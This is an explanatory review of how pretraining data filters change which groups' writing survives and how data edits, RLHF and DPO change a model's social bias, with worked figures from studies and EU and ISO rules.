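If 1,000 of a million pages (0.1%) are in a dialect, and a filter keeps 10% of mainstream pages but only 4% of dialect pages, then 99,900 mainstream pages and 40 dialect pages remain. The dialect's share falls from 0.1% to 0.04%. For a small group, the new share is roughly the old share multiplied by the ratio of the group's retention rate to the mainstream rate, here 0.4. A filter that kept 10% of both would still discard 900 dialect pages, but the dialect's share would stay at 0.1%.

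Developers usually apply several filters in a row, so the differences multiply. A second filter with the same pass rates would reduce the dialect's share to 0.016%, leaving one or two pages of the original 1,000. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes how DCLM-Baseline was filtered. The first filters, which imitate those of RefinedWeb, left 13% of a sample of web text. The developers then removed duplicates and applied a quality classifier. In Deas and colleagues' counts, AAL makes up 0.12% of RefinedWeb and 0.01% of DCLM-Baseline. The later steps may explain much of that difference, though the two corpora also started from different collections of web pages.

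### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Location, like dialect, can help identify whose writing a filter removes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble books, Wikipedia and pages linked in popular Reddit posts. They applied it to 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools and used each school's address to match its newspaper to census data.

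They then estimated how a school's average score, from 0 to 100, varied with several factors at once, using the 968 schools with enough data:

| Difference between schools | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|
| County is entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Local homes are worth twice as much | +1.0 |
| School has twice as many students | +0.6 |
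| School is public instead of private | +1.5 |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. For example, one public school might have 2,000 students and be in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students and be in a county that is 80% rural, in an area where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. By these estimates, the first school's newspaper would score about 13 points higher. Even so, these factors and a few others explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

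Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what students chose to write about. The filter would still remove more text from poorer and more rural areas, but the effect of subject suggests that changing the reference text to cover more subjects and styles might narrow the gap.

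The scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites had similar scores. For English exam essays, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the exam question mattered far more than how well the candidate wrote. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction, and lower even than fan fiction. These results make it difficult for developers to defend the social gap as a side effect of selecting accurate or skilful writing.

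### Whose websites do filters remove?

School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and none of their writers are adults. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers in *AboutMe*, collecting 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. Software extracted each site's main topic and country and, for individuals, the creator's occupation or other social role. The researchers then applied ten filters, some for quality and some for English text, to another page from each site.

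Since developers use different cut-offs, the team considered two extremes, keeping only the highest-scoring 10% of pages and removing only the lowest-scoring 10%. A filter that treated all groups equally would keep or remove about 10% of each group's pages. With a version of the GPT-3 filter, removing the bottom tenth removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages, while keeping the top tenth kept 38% of news correspondents' pages. Filters trained on other reference texts favoured different groups. One trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages, and one trained on Wikipedia kept 33% of sopranos' pages.

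The filters sometimes favoured less powerful groups. Nearly every filter favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to get lower quality scores, but the relationship was weak. A country's scores were not significantly related to the size of its economy.

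Several filters gave low scores to English pages from Asia, which was the clearest regional pattern. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Language filters sometimes fail to recognise English that contains many local names, and some of the pages do mix languages. Topic influenced the quality classifiers more than region did, but language filters penalised Asian pages even after the researchers adjusted for topic. Ziems and colleagues write that filtering also often removes minority dialects and languages with little text online, because they are hard for software to identify.

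Wettig and colleagues tested their QuRating scores, which approximate a language model's judgements, on the AboutMe websites. For each rating, they kept 10% of the pages, using the same weighted random sampling as in their training experiments. The table shows how many pages they kept from some of the most and least favoured groups.

| Rating | Favoured role | Disfavoured role | Most favoured region | Least favoured region |
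|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art therapist, 17% | YouTuber, 8% | Southern Europe, 12% | Eastern Asia, 8% |
| Facts and trivia | Postdoctoral fellow, 19% | Manicurist, 6% | Central Asia, 13% | Southern Asia, 10% |
| Educational value | Pathologist, 18% | Band, 6% | Sub-Saharan Africa, 10% | Eastern Asia, 8% |
| Required expertise | Postdoctoral fellow, 22% | "Mommy", 6% | Eastern Europe, 12% | Pacific Islands, 10% |

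The ratings for facts and expertise tended to remove pages by people in conventionally female roles, including mothers, manicurists and quilters, although the language model was not asked to judge who wrote a text. A rating for expertise favours a researcher's page over a page about family life, and more women than men may write about family life. Regional differences were small by comparison. The ratings affected groups slightly more evenly than the filters that Lucy and colleagues tested, but this depended on selecting pages partly at random. When Wettig and colleagues took only the highest-rated pages, the gaps between groups became far larger.

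### Filters for offensive text

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text on English sentences from the web. C4's list of blocked words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. A list of hateful terms did the opposite for transgender people, flagging 3.5% of the sentences that mentioned them and 5.7% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender.

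These rates are high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't measure how likely C4's list is to remove an ordinary sentence about a transgender person. They do suggest that when such a sentence is flagged, sexual vocabulary is more often the reason.

Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. This probably overstates how often the filters are wrong in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. A better list would not settle which sentences to remove, because the students' reasons conflicted. They wanted to remove some advertisements for sex work because the ads treated women as commodities, but keep similar ones because removing them would make sex workers invisible.

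### Documenting what a dataset contains

Developers can at least record such choices. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6* lists several formats for this, including datasheets, data statements, data nutrition labels and dataset cards. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset's purpose, creation, contents and recommended uses. A data statement describes the language varieties in a dataset and the backgrounds of the people who wrote and labelled the text. Most formats also cover the sources, the processing steps and the demographic groups represented.

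*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes a documentation checklist for datasets and separate guidance on diversity and on the criteria for excluding data. The exclusion criteria matter because a description of the finished corpus doesn't show what the filters removed. Lucy and colleagues found that developers sometimes describe their filtering too vaguely for others to reproduce it. Stranisci and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a word list should also publish how often it flags text about different groups. With retention rates like these, a reader could use the formula above to calculate how each filter changes a group's share.

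Documentation is limited because few web pages state the author's race or gender. Developers have to estimate them, and the AAL classifier shows that such estimates can be badly wrong. Lucy and colleagues chose not to infer either one, partly because of the risk of error. A datasheet may therefore contain the least information about the groups that are hardest to identify.

### Standards and law

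ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) published the part on quality measures in November 2024. The final draft of that part, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers 23 characteristics of data, including balance, diversity and representativeness as well as familiar ones such as accuracy and completeness.

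The standard is voluntary and leaves the main decisions to developers. Each organisation selects the characteristics that matter for its purpose and sets its own criteria for acceptable data, which need not be numerical. The standard defines the target population as the one about which a project draws conclusions, so a developer could compare the share of AAL in a corpus with the share of AAL speakers among expected users. However, the standard sets no limit on how large the difference can be.

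Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The article doesn't set a minimum share of the data for any group, and it doesn't apply to every chatbot.

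These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, education and credit. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved this to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the date as 2 August 2028 on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

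The same amendment covers the use of sensitive data to detect bias. To check whether a dataset under-represents an ethnic or religious group, a developer may need to know who belongs to that group, and European privacy law restricts the use of such information. According to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the original Act allowed developers to use this information for detecting bias only in high-risk systems. The new Article 4a provides a broader legal basis, but still requires that the sensitive data be strictly necessary and that anonymised or synthetic data would not suffice.

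## Whether changing the training data changes a model's bias

Quality filters change whose writing a model learns from, but this does not show that they change its bias. To find out, researchers have to train one model on the original text and another on an altered version, then compare the two. Ordinary changes, such as a different corpus or a stricter filter, have mostly moved bias scores by little more than chance would. Edits aimed at a particular bias have worked better, though mostly in small models and for gender bias.

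### Twenty-five recipes for the same model

Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models from DataDecide, a collection that other researchers built to compare pretraining data. The models all have about a billion parameters and the same design, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens. They differ only in their data recipe, meaning the sources of the text and how strictly the developers filtered it. The team measured how often each finished model preferred the stereotype on the revised CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet.

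All 25 models preferred the stereotype more than half the time on both tests. The table shows some of the scores.

| Data recipe | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.29% | 60.40% |
| Falcon+CC (web text) | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by DCLM classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by DCLM classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
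| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.40% | 60.30% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00% | 59.97% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 57.19% | 61.40% |

Keeping only the 10% of documents ranked highest by a copy of the DCLM classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for Falcon+CC but lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. It raised the StereoSet score for both.

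Removing Reddit from Dolma hardly changed the overall scores. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues also found that removing any of the sources they tried increased stereotyping about physical appearance on CrowS-Pairs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because they compared every model with the same Dolma model. If that model happened to score low on the 72 pairs about appearance, all the others would seem to stereotype more.

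The researchers also mixed Dolma with DCLM-Baseline. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, the StereoSet score went from 60.97% to 61.82%, 61.40%, 63.49% and 61.92%, with no steady trend. The CrowS-Pairs score rose at every step, by 3 points in total. If the mix had no effect, five scores would fall in rising order only once in 120 times, so there may be a small real difference between the two corpora on that test.

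### How much of the difference is chance?

Each recipe produced only one model, so part of any difference between recipes comes from the random seed. To give an idea of how much, the table compares the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points, across recipes and across the ten versions of Pythia 410M that differ only in their seed.

| Test and bias type | 25 recipes | 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
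| CrowS-Pairs, overall | 1.77 | 1.21 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 2.76 | 1.31 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 2.28 | 2.25 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance | 3.93 | 5.91 |
| StereoSet, overall | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| StereoSet, gender | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| StereoSet, race | 1.76 | 1.10 |

Independent sources of variation add up as squares. For gender on CrowS-Pairs, the square is about 1.5 for seeds (1.21²) and about 3.1 for recipes (1.77²), so seeds alone would produce roughly half of the variation between recipes. This estimate is rough because the seed models are smaller and learned from a different corpus. It suggests that recipes affect gender bias on CrowS-Pairs, but on the same test they made no more difference to race bias than the seed did.

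Two models trained with the same recipe would typically differ by about 1.7 points on CrowS-Pairs (1.21 × √2), so the 1.85-point drop is unremarkable. The 3.70-point rise is about twice that difference, which is not surprising for one of the larger shifts among so many comparisons.

Keeping only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline as scored by the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which selects pages for educational value, lowered the CrowS-Pairs result by 7.15 points, over four times the typical difference. Keeping the top 10% lowered it by 3.75. Educational pages may contain fewer casual remarks about groups of people, but the experiment cannot show whether that is the reason. The model trained on the top 3% still chose the stereotype on 60% of StereoSet items. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself, which was selected with the same kind of classifier, had ordinary scores on both tests, so a developer could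 not count on this filter to reduce bias in another corpus.

### Removing toxic text

None of these recipes was designed to reduce bias. Toxicity filters come closer, since they remove text that a classifier rates as abusive, but they can also make models less capable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on versions of the C4 corpus filtered at several levels of strictness. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the least toxic but also the worst at recognising toxicity. A filter that kept 61% of the text lowered the average score on unrelated question-answering tests by 2.7%, though having less text may explain part of this loss.

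In the same study, filtering for quality improved most test scores but made the models' output more toxic. Text that scores well for quality can still contain toxic material. Books, for example, scored well but contained more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) notes that toxicity filters can also marginalise dialects and mentions of minorities.

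In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned whether developers should remove toxic text at all. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and they trained each version twice. After trying to make the models less toxic, they had them continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100.

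| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. The difference was largest for steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, while weak steering made it only slightly worse.

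Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and has to fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions. Some directions therefore overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept has a direction of its own, and 1 means it shares one completely. If toxicity shares much of its direction with, say, informal speech, pushing the model away from one also pushes it away from the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In OLMo 1B, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity also detected toxicity slightly better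 after training on 4chan.

The benefit of toxic text for steering peaked when it made up around 10% of the training data, then shrank. The researchers advise developers to find the best amount by experiment. Their toxicity measure also misses many stereotypes. For example, courteous reference letters that describe men as brilliant and women as kind would get low toxicity scores.

### Swapping the words for groups

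Counterfactual data augmentation targets stereotypes more directly by adding a copy of each sentence that mentions a group, with the group changed. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), the copy of "the guy programmed at his computer" is "the woman programmed at her computer". If a corpus uses "she" for 70 nurses and "he" for 30, the copies add 70 uses of "he" and 30 of "she", making 100 of each. Replacing the originals would instead reverse the imbalance.

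*Pythia* (2023) tests a blunter change. It takes partly trained models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeats the last 7% of pretraining (21 billion tokens) with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one. The text and its order are otherwise the same, so any difference between the retrained models and the originals comes from the pronouns.

Gender bias fell at every model size on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, a test of which pronoun a model links to which occupation. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The models became only slightly worse at predicting text. These results are strong evidence that pronouns in the training text affect gender bias, but they don't show that changing the pronouns makes a model fair. A model that always preferred "she" would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers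 of typically male and typically female jobs, and would wrongly appear unbiased.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed less of the text. They gave OLMo 2 WinoBias sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked it who "she" was. They selected the sentence pairs that the model answered correctly with the stereotypical pronoun and incorrectly with the other one. They then went back to an early stage of pretraining, found the documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs, and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. They repeated 500 training steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B model.

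In both models, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and other pronouns shrank for typically male and typically female occupations. The documents only had to contain the occupation and the pronoun, even if the two referred to different people. The test covered only pairs on which the model had shown bias, early in its training, so it does not measure how much less biased a finished model would be.

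A parallel experiment by the same team helps show whether word associations cause what a model learns or merely accompany it. The researchers took the stretch of training during which the model had learned a fact and replaced every document in it that mentioned both halves of the fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. To prevent the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either word, which meant changing between 17% and 44% of the text. If stereotypes behave like facts, deleting the sentences that link a group to a trait would weaken the stereotype without eliminating it.

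Swapping also works better for gender than for most other categories. English pronouns come in pairs, but religions and nationalities don't, and replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" in a sentence about Ramadan makes it false. A dialect has no single word to swap, so the method can't easily address covert bias.

### Testing remedies on small models

Training a large model repeatedly to compare remedies is too expensive for most researchers. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) uses BabyLMs as a much cheaper substitute. These models are trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered, from sources including speech to children, subtitles and Wikipedia. The BabyLM in the study predicts missing words, as BERT does, and takes about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor, compared with over 500 for BERT.

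The researchers first applied existing debiasing methods to trained models of both kinds. The resulting changes in bias and performance were closely correlated between the two kinds, at 0.98. This figure somewhat overstates how closely the substitute matches the other model, because it is based on only a few methods and on a technique that selects the combination of bias and performance on which the two models agree best.

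They then trained BabyLMs from scratch on altered text and measured bias with the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet:

- Adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced bias. Learning was slower at first, but performance nearly caught up. Adding the same number of random duplicates cost as much performance and reduced bias only slightly, so the balance mattered more than the repetition. Four random seeds gave similar results.
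- Deleting the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful also reduced bias, at a small cost in performance. Deleting as many harmless sentences had the same cost, but did not reduce bias as much.
- Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely slightly improved performance but barely reduced bias.
- Having another model randomly change references to race and gender throughout the corpus reduced bias more than the gender swaps did, and slightly improved performance.

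These experiments are more informative than most because their comparisons with random duplicates and harmless deletions rule out corpus size as the explanation. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that polite rewriting failed because Llama introduced its own biases. Alternatively, the rewriting may have worked as intended, changing the tone of each sentence but preserving its meaning, including any prejudice.

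The researchers recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, which others should then check on larger models. BabyLMs are also too weak to test whether a remedy helps with tasks such as screening job applicants.

### Do curated sources help?

Some developers hope to avoid the problem by choosing reputable sources. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) describe a collection for training a Dutch language model, with 36 billion tokens of Dutch and larger amounts of English and computer code. They selected mostly curated and moderated text and avoided sources such as Reddit, hoping to reduce harmful bias and offensive content.

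Curated sources could plausibly reduce a model's bias, but the evidence from other corpora is not encouraging. Removing Reddit from Dolma left the overall bias scores almost unchanged. The Dutch collection also includes digitised archives that are at least 100 years old. Such documents can be carefully edited and still describe women or colonised peoples in ways that few publishers would now accept. Training one copy of a model on curated text and another on ordinary text would show whether the choice of sources helps.

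### The case for fixing bias in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervening during pretraining, because on their tests overall bias appears early and later stages barely change it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly against what they call the "fix it in post" mentality. They cite DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the model.

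Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict a model's bias from its training setup, then correct it during training, and eventually design training that produces a chosen result. They admit the field is far from this. A developer might want, for example, an image generator to show women in each profession as often as US labour statistics do. Matching those proportions in the training data is not enough, since models can amplify imbalances, and the researchers know of no training method that reliably produces them in the generated images.

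They also address the objection that companies are releasing models now and cannot wait for a theory. They accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but argue that such fixes tend to be brittle and don't show developers how to prevent the next failure.

The 25 recipes complicate this argument because choosing a different corpus or filter is an intervention in pretraining, and it mostly did not help. But the recipes tested sources and quality filters, not remedies for bias, so they are weak evidence of what a deliberate attempt to reduce bias could achieve. The pronoun experiments are better evidence that altering the text can work. For now, they support editing the text to address a specific bias much more than they support choosing "better" data.

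The Pythia experiments also suggest that bias can be corrected after it forms. The models had finished 93% of their pretraining when the researchers changed the pronouns in the training data, and the bias of the largest model still reversed. An association that forms early may last mainly because later training text keeps repeating it. If so, a developer could pretrain a model normally and edit only the final portion of the data, which would take far less computation than starting again. That portion still contained 21 billion tokens, so the result does not show that a short round of fine-tuning would be enough.

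In Li and colleagues' experiments, the least toxic base model was not the least toxic after correction. They recommend planning pretraining and post-training together, and leave open whether their finding extends beyond toxicity. If it extends to stereotypes, the text that produces the least biased base model may not produce the least biased model after human feedback.

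## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Human feedback is applied to a model that has already learned stereotypes, and it makes some of the model's possible answers more likely and others less likely. How far a stereotype shifts depends on how often the model produced it before, how strongly raters preferred other answers, and how much the developer allows the model to change. The mathematics is simple enough to calculate the shift in small examples.

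### From prompts to comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Developers have added many techniques since then, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still organises an introduction to post-training around the same recipe:

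1. The team gathered prompts, mostly from customers who had tried earlier models on OpenAI's website. More than 96% of the data was in English.
2. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
3. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the fine-tuned model. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.
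4. The team trained a reward model to predict which answer in each pair the contractor had preferred.
5. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to raise its scores. No human judged these answers.

The comparisons record which answer ranked higher but not why. A contractor could rank an answer lower because they disliked a stereotype in it or because they thought it was too short. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, the team prioritized helpfulness during training.

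### Turning choices into scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces its last layer, so that it produces a single number for an answer instead of probabilities for the next token. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as QuRating does for documents, to turn the difference between two answers' rewards into a predicted probability that a rater prefers the first. As in pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, here the rater's choice:

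loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *r* is the reward.

If the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another, the loss is 0.31 when a rater prefers that answer and 1.31 when the rater prefers the other. Over many raters, the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of raters who prefer each answer matches the real share. A gap of 1 therefore means about 73% of raters prefer the first answer, and a gap of 3 means about 95% do. Each rater says only which answer is better, so the gap reflects how widely raters agree, not how strongly any of them feels.

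Only differences between rewards matter. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions.

### The penalty for changing too much

If a developer simply maximised the reward, the model would learn to give the highest-scoring answer every time. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out, a 51% majority among raters would then decide 100% of the model's answers. The reward model is also reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

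average of r(y) − λ × average of log [P(y) / P₀(y)]

Here y is an answer, and P₀(y) and P(y) are its probabilities under the starting model and the model in training. Both averages are over the answers that the model in training writes. The second average is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero if the model has not changed. The weight λ (β in many papers) sets how strongly training penalizes change.

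This problem has an exact solution. At the optimum, r(y) − λ log [P(y) / P₀(y)] must have the same value for every answer, because otherwise the model could do better by moving some probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for P(y) gives:

P(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief: the old probability is the prior, and exp(r(y) / λ) is the evidence. An answer's new probability always depends on its old one.

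### What this does to a stereotype

Suppose a model completes a sentence with a stereotype 80% of the time and with a neutral phrase 20% of the time. The reward model scores the neutral phrase 1 point higher, and λ is 0.5. The probability of the neutral phrase relative to the stereotype rises by a factor of exp(1 / 0.5) = e², or about 7.39. The odds of the stereotype fall from 4 to 4 / 7.39 ≈ 0.54, so its probability falls to about 35%.

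The table shows how often the model would use the stereotype with other rewards and penalties.

| Raters who prefer the neutral phrase | Reward gap | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 71% | 60% | 3% |
| 73% | 1 | 60% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 88% | 2 | 35% | 7% | under 0.1% |

The result also depends on how often the model used the stereotype to begin with. If it had done so 99% of the time, a reward gap of 1 point against the stereotype, with λ at 0.5, would only reduce that to 93%. If the reward favoured the stereotype by 1 point, with the same λ, a starting share of 80% would rise to 97%.

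Lowering λ to remove a stereotype also magnifies every other difference in reward, including the reward model's mistakes, and makes the model's answers less varied.

Xiao and colleagues object to the penalty itself because it passes the starting model's leaning on to the trained model even when the reward model is perfect. In the example, 27% of raters prefer the stereotype, yet with λ at 1 the trained model uses it 60% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the starting model almost never gives one of two answers and RLHF can't restore it. They found that this is a practical problem. When they drew pairs of answers from two small models, the starting model usually assigned one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

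An alternative method rewards variety instead of closeness to the starting model, so that the model gives each answer as often as the reward model implies people prefer it. The plain version made one of the two tested models write gibberish. A version that kept the usual penalty for improbable text worked better, and reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other.

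Matching raters' preferences makes sense for matters of taste, such as whether to suggest tea or coffee, but is less suitable for stereotypes. A model that perfectly matched the raters in the example would still use the stereotype 27% of the time, and a developer may well want a lower rate.

### Reaching the same target without a reward model

DPO comes from rearranging the solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve it for the reward:

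r(y) = λ log [P(y) / P₀(y)] + λ log Z

Z is very hard to calculate, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But two answers to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

loss = −log σ( λ log [P(A) / P₀(A)] − λ log [P(B) / P₀(B)] )

where A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one. This contains only the probabilities of the two answers under the new and old models, so a developer can train the language model on the comparisons directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the result as much simpler and more stable than RLHF. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

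In the example, 73% of raters prefer the neutral phrase, so the average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1. With λ at 0.5, the odds of the neutral phrase have to grow by a factor of e², from 0.25 to 1.85, which again lowers the probability of the stereotype to 35%.

DPO and RLHF are equivalent only in theory. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas in RLHF the model keeps writing new ones for the reward model to score. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF in models of up to 6 billion parameters, but Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which RLHF did better.

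### Feedback corrects only what the comparisons reveal

Now suppose that no rater compared two completions that differed in whether they used the stereotype, so the data contain no preference for the neutral phrase. If the reward gap is therefore zero, the factor is exp(0) = 1, and the model still uses the stereotype 80% of the time. Adding raters or lowering λ would not change this.

Preference data will probably contain few comparisons between a stereotyped answer and a neutral one, because raters usually compare answers that the model itself wrote. If the model uses a stereotype 80% of the time and a developer draws two answers at random, only one of them will contain it in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the model uses the stereotype 99% of the time, that share falls to 2%. Raters therefore get fewer chances to choose a neutral answer when the stereotype is stronger, unless the developer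 deliberately adds neutral answers. The prompts also have to concern the subject of the stereotype. InstructGPT's contractors noted whether answers denigrated a protected group, but such answers to customers' prompts were too rare for Ouyang and colleagues to find significant differences between models.

Raters can only choose the better of the answers they see. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) used an automatic tool to measure toxicity in a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The tool classified 8.6% of the rejected answers and 5.7% of the preferred ones as highly toxic. Preference training on such pairs discourages toxicity overall, but fine-tuning a model to imitate the preferred answers teaches it some toxic ones.

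*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits three preference datasets encourage, on a scale where 0 means no preference either way. All three favoured longer answers, with scores from 0.16 to 0.34. Two favoured politeness, at 0.14 and 0.15, but general votes from a chatbot arena, where people compare two models' answers, scored only 0.01. These votes also barely encouraged less harmful answers or ones that raised ethical considerations. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that the public datasets behind several reward models contain very little text resembling African American Language (AAL), so those models had few examples of how raters judge it.

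### Reward models have leanings of their own

A reward model scores every answer, including kinds that no rater compared. It need not score two unfamiliar answers equally, so a gap of exactly zero between their scores is an idealisation. Those scores depend on what the model learned from other comparisons and on the language model it started from.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found several unintended preferences in five reward models, four of them recent and highly ranked. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. This could matter for social bias because the right answer to many BBQ questions is "unknown". A reward model that gives uncertain answers lower scores might score a confident stereotype higher, even if no rater preferred the stereotype,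 though Fein and colleagues did not test this.

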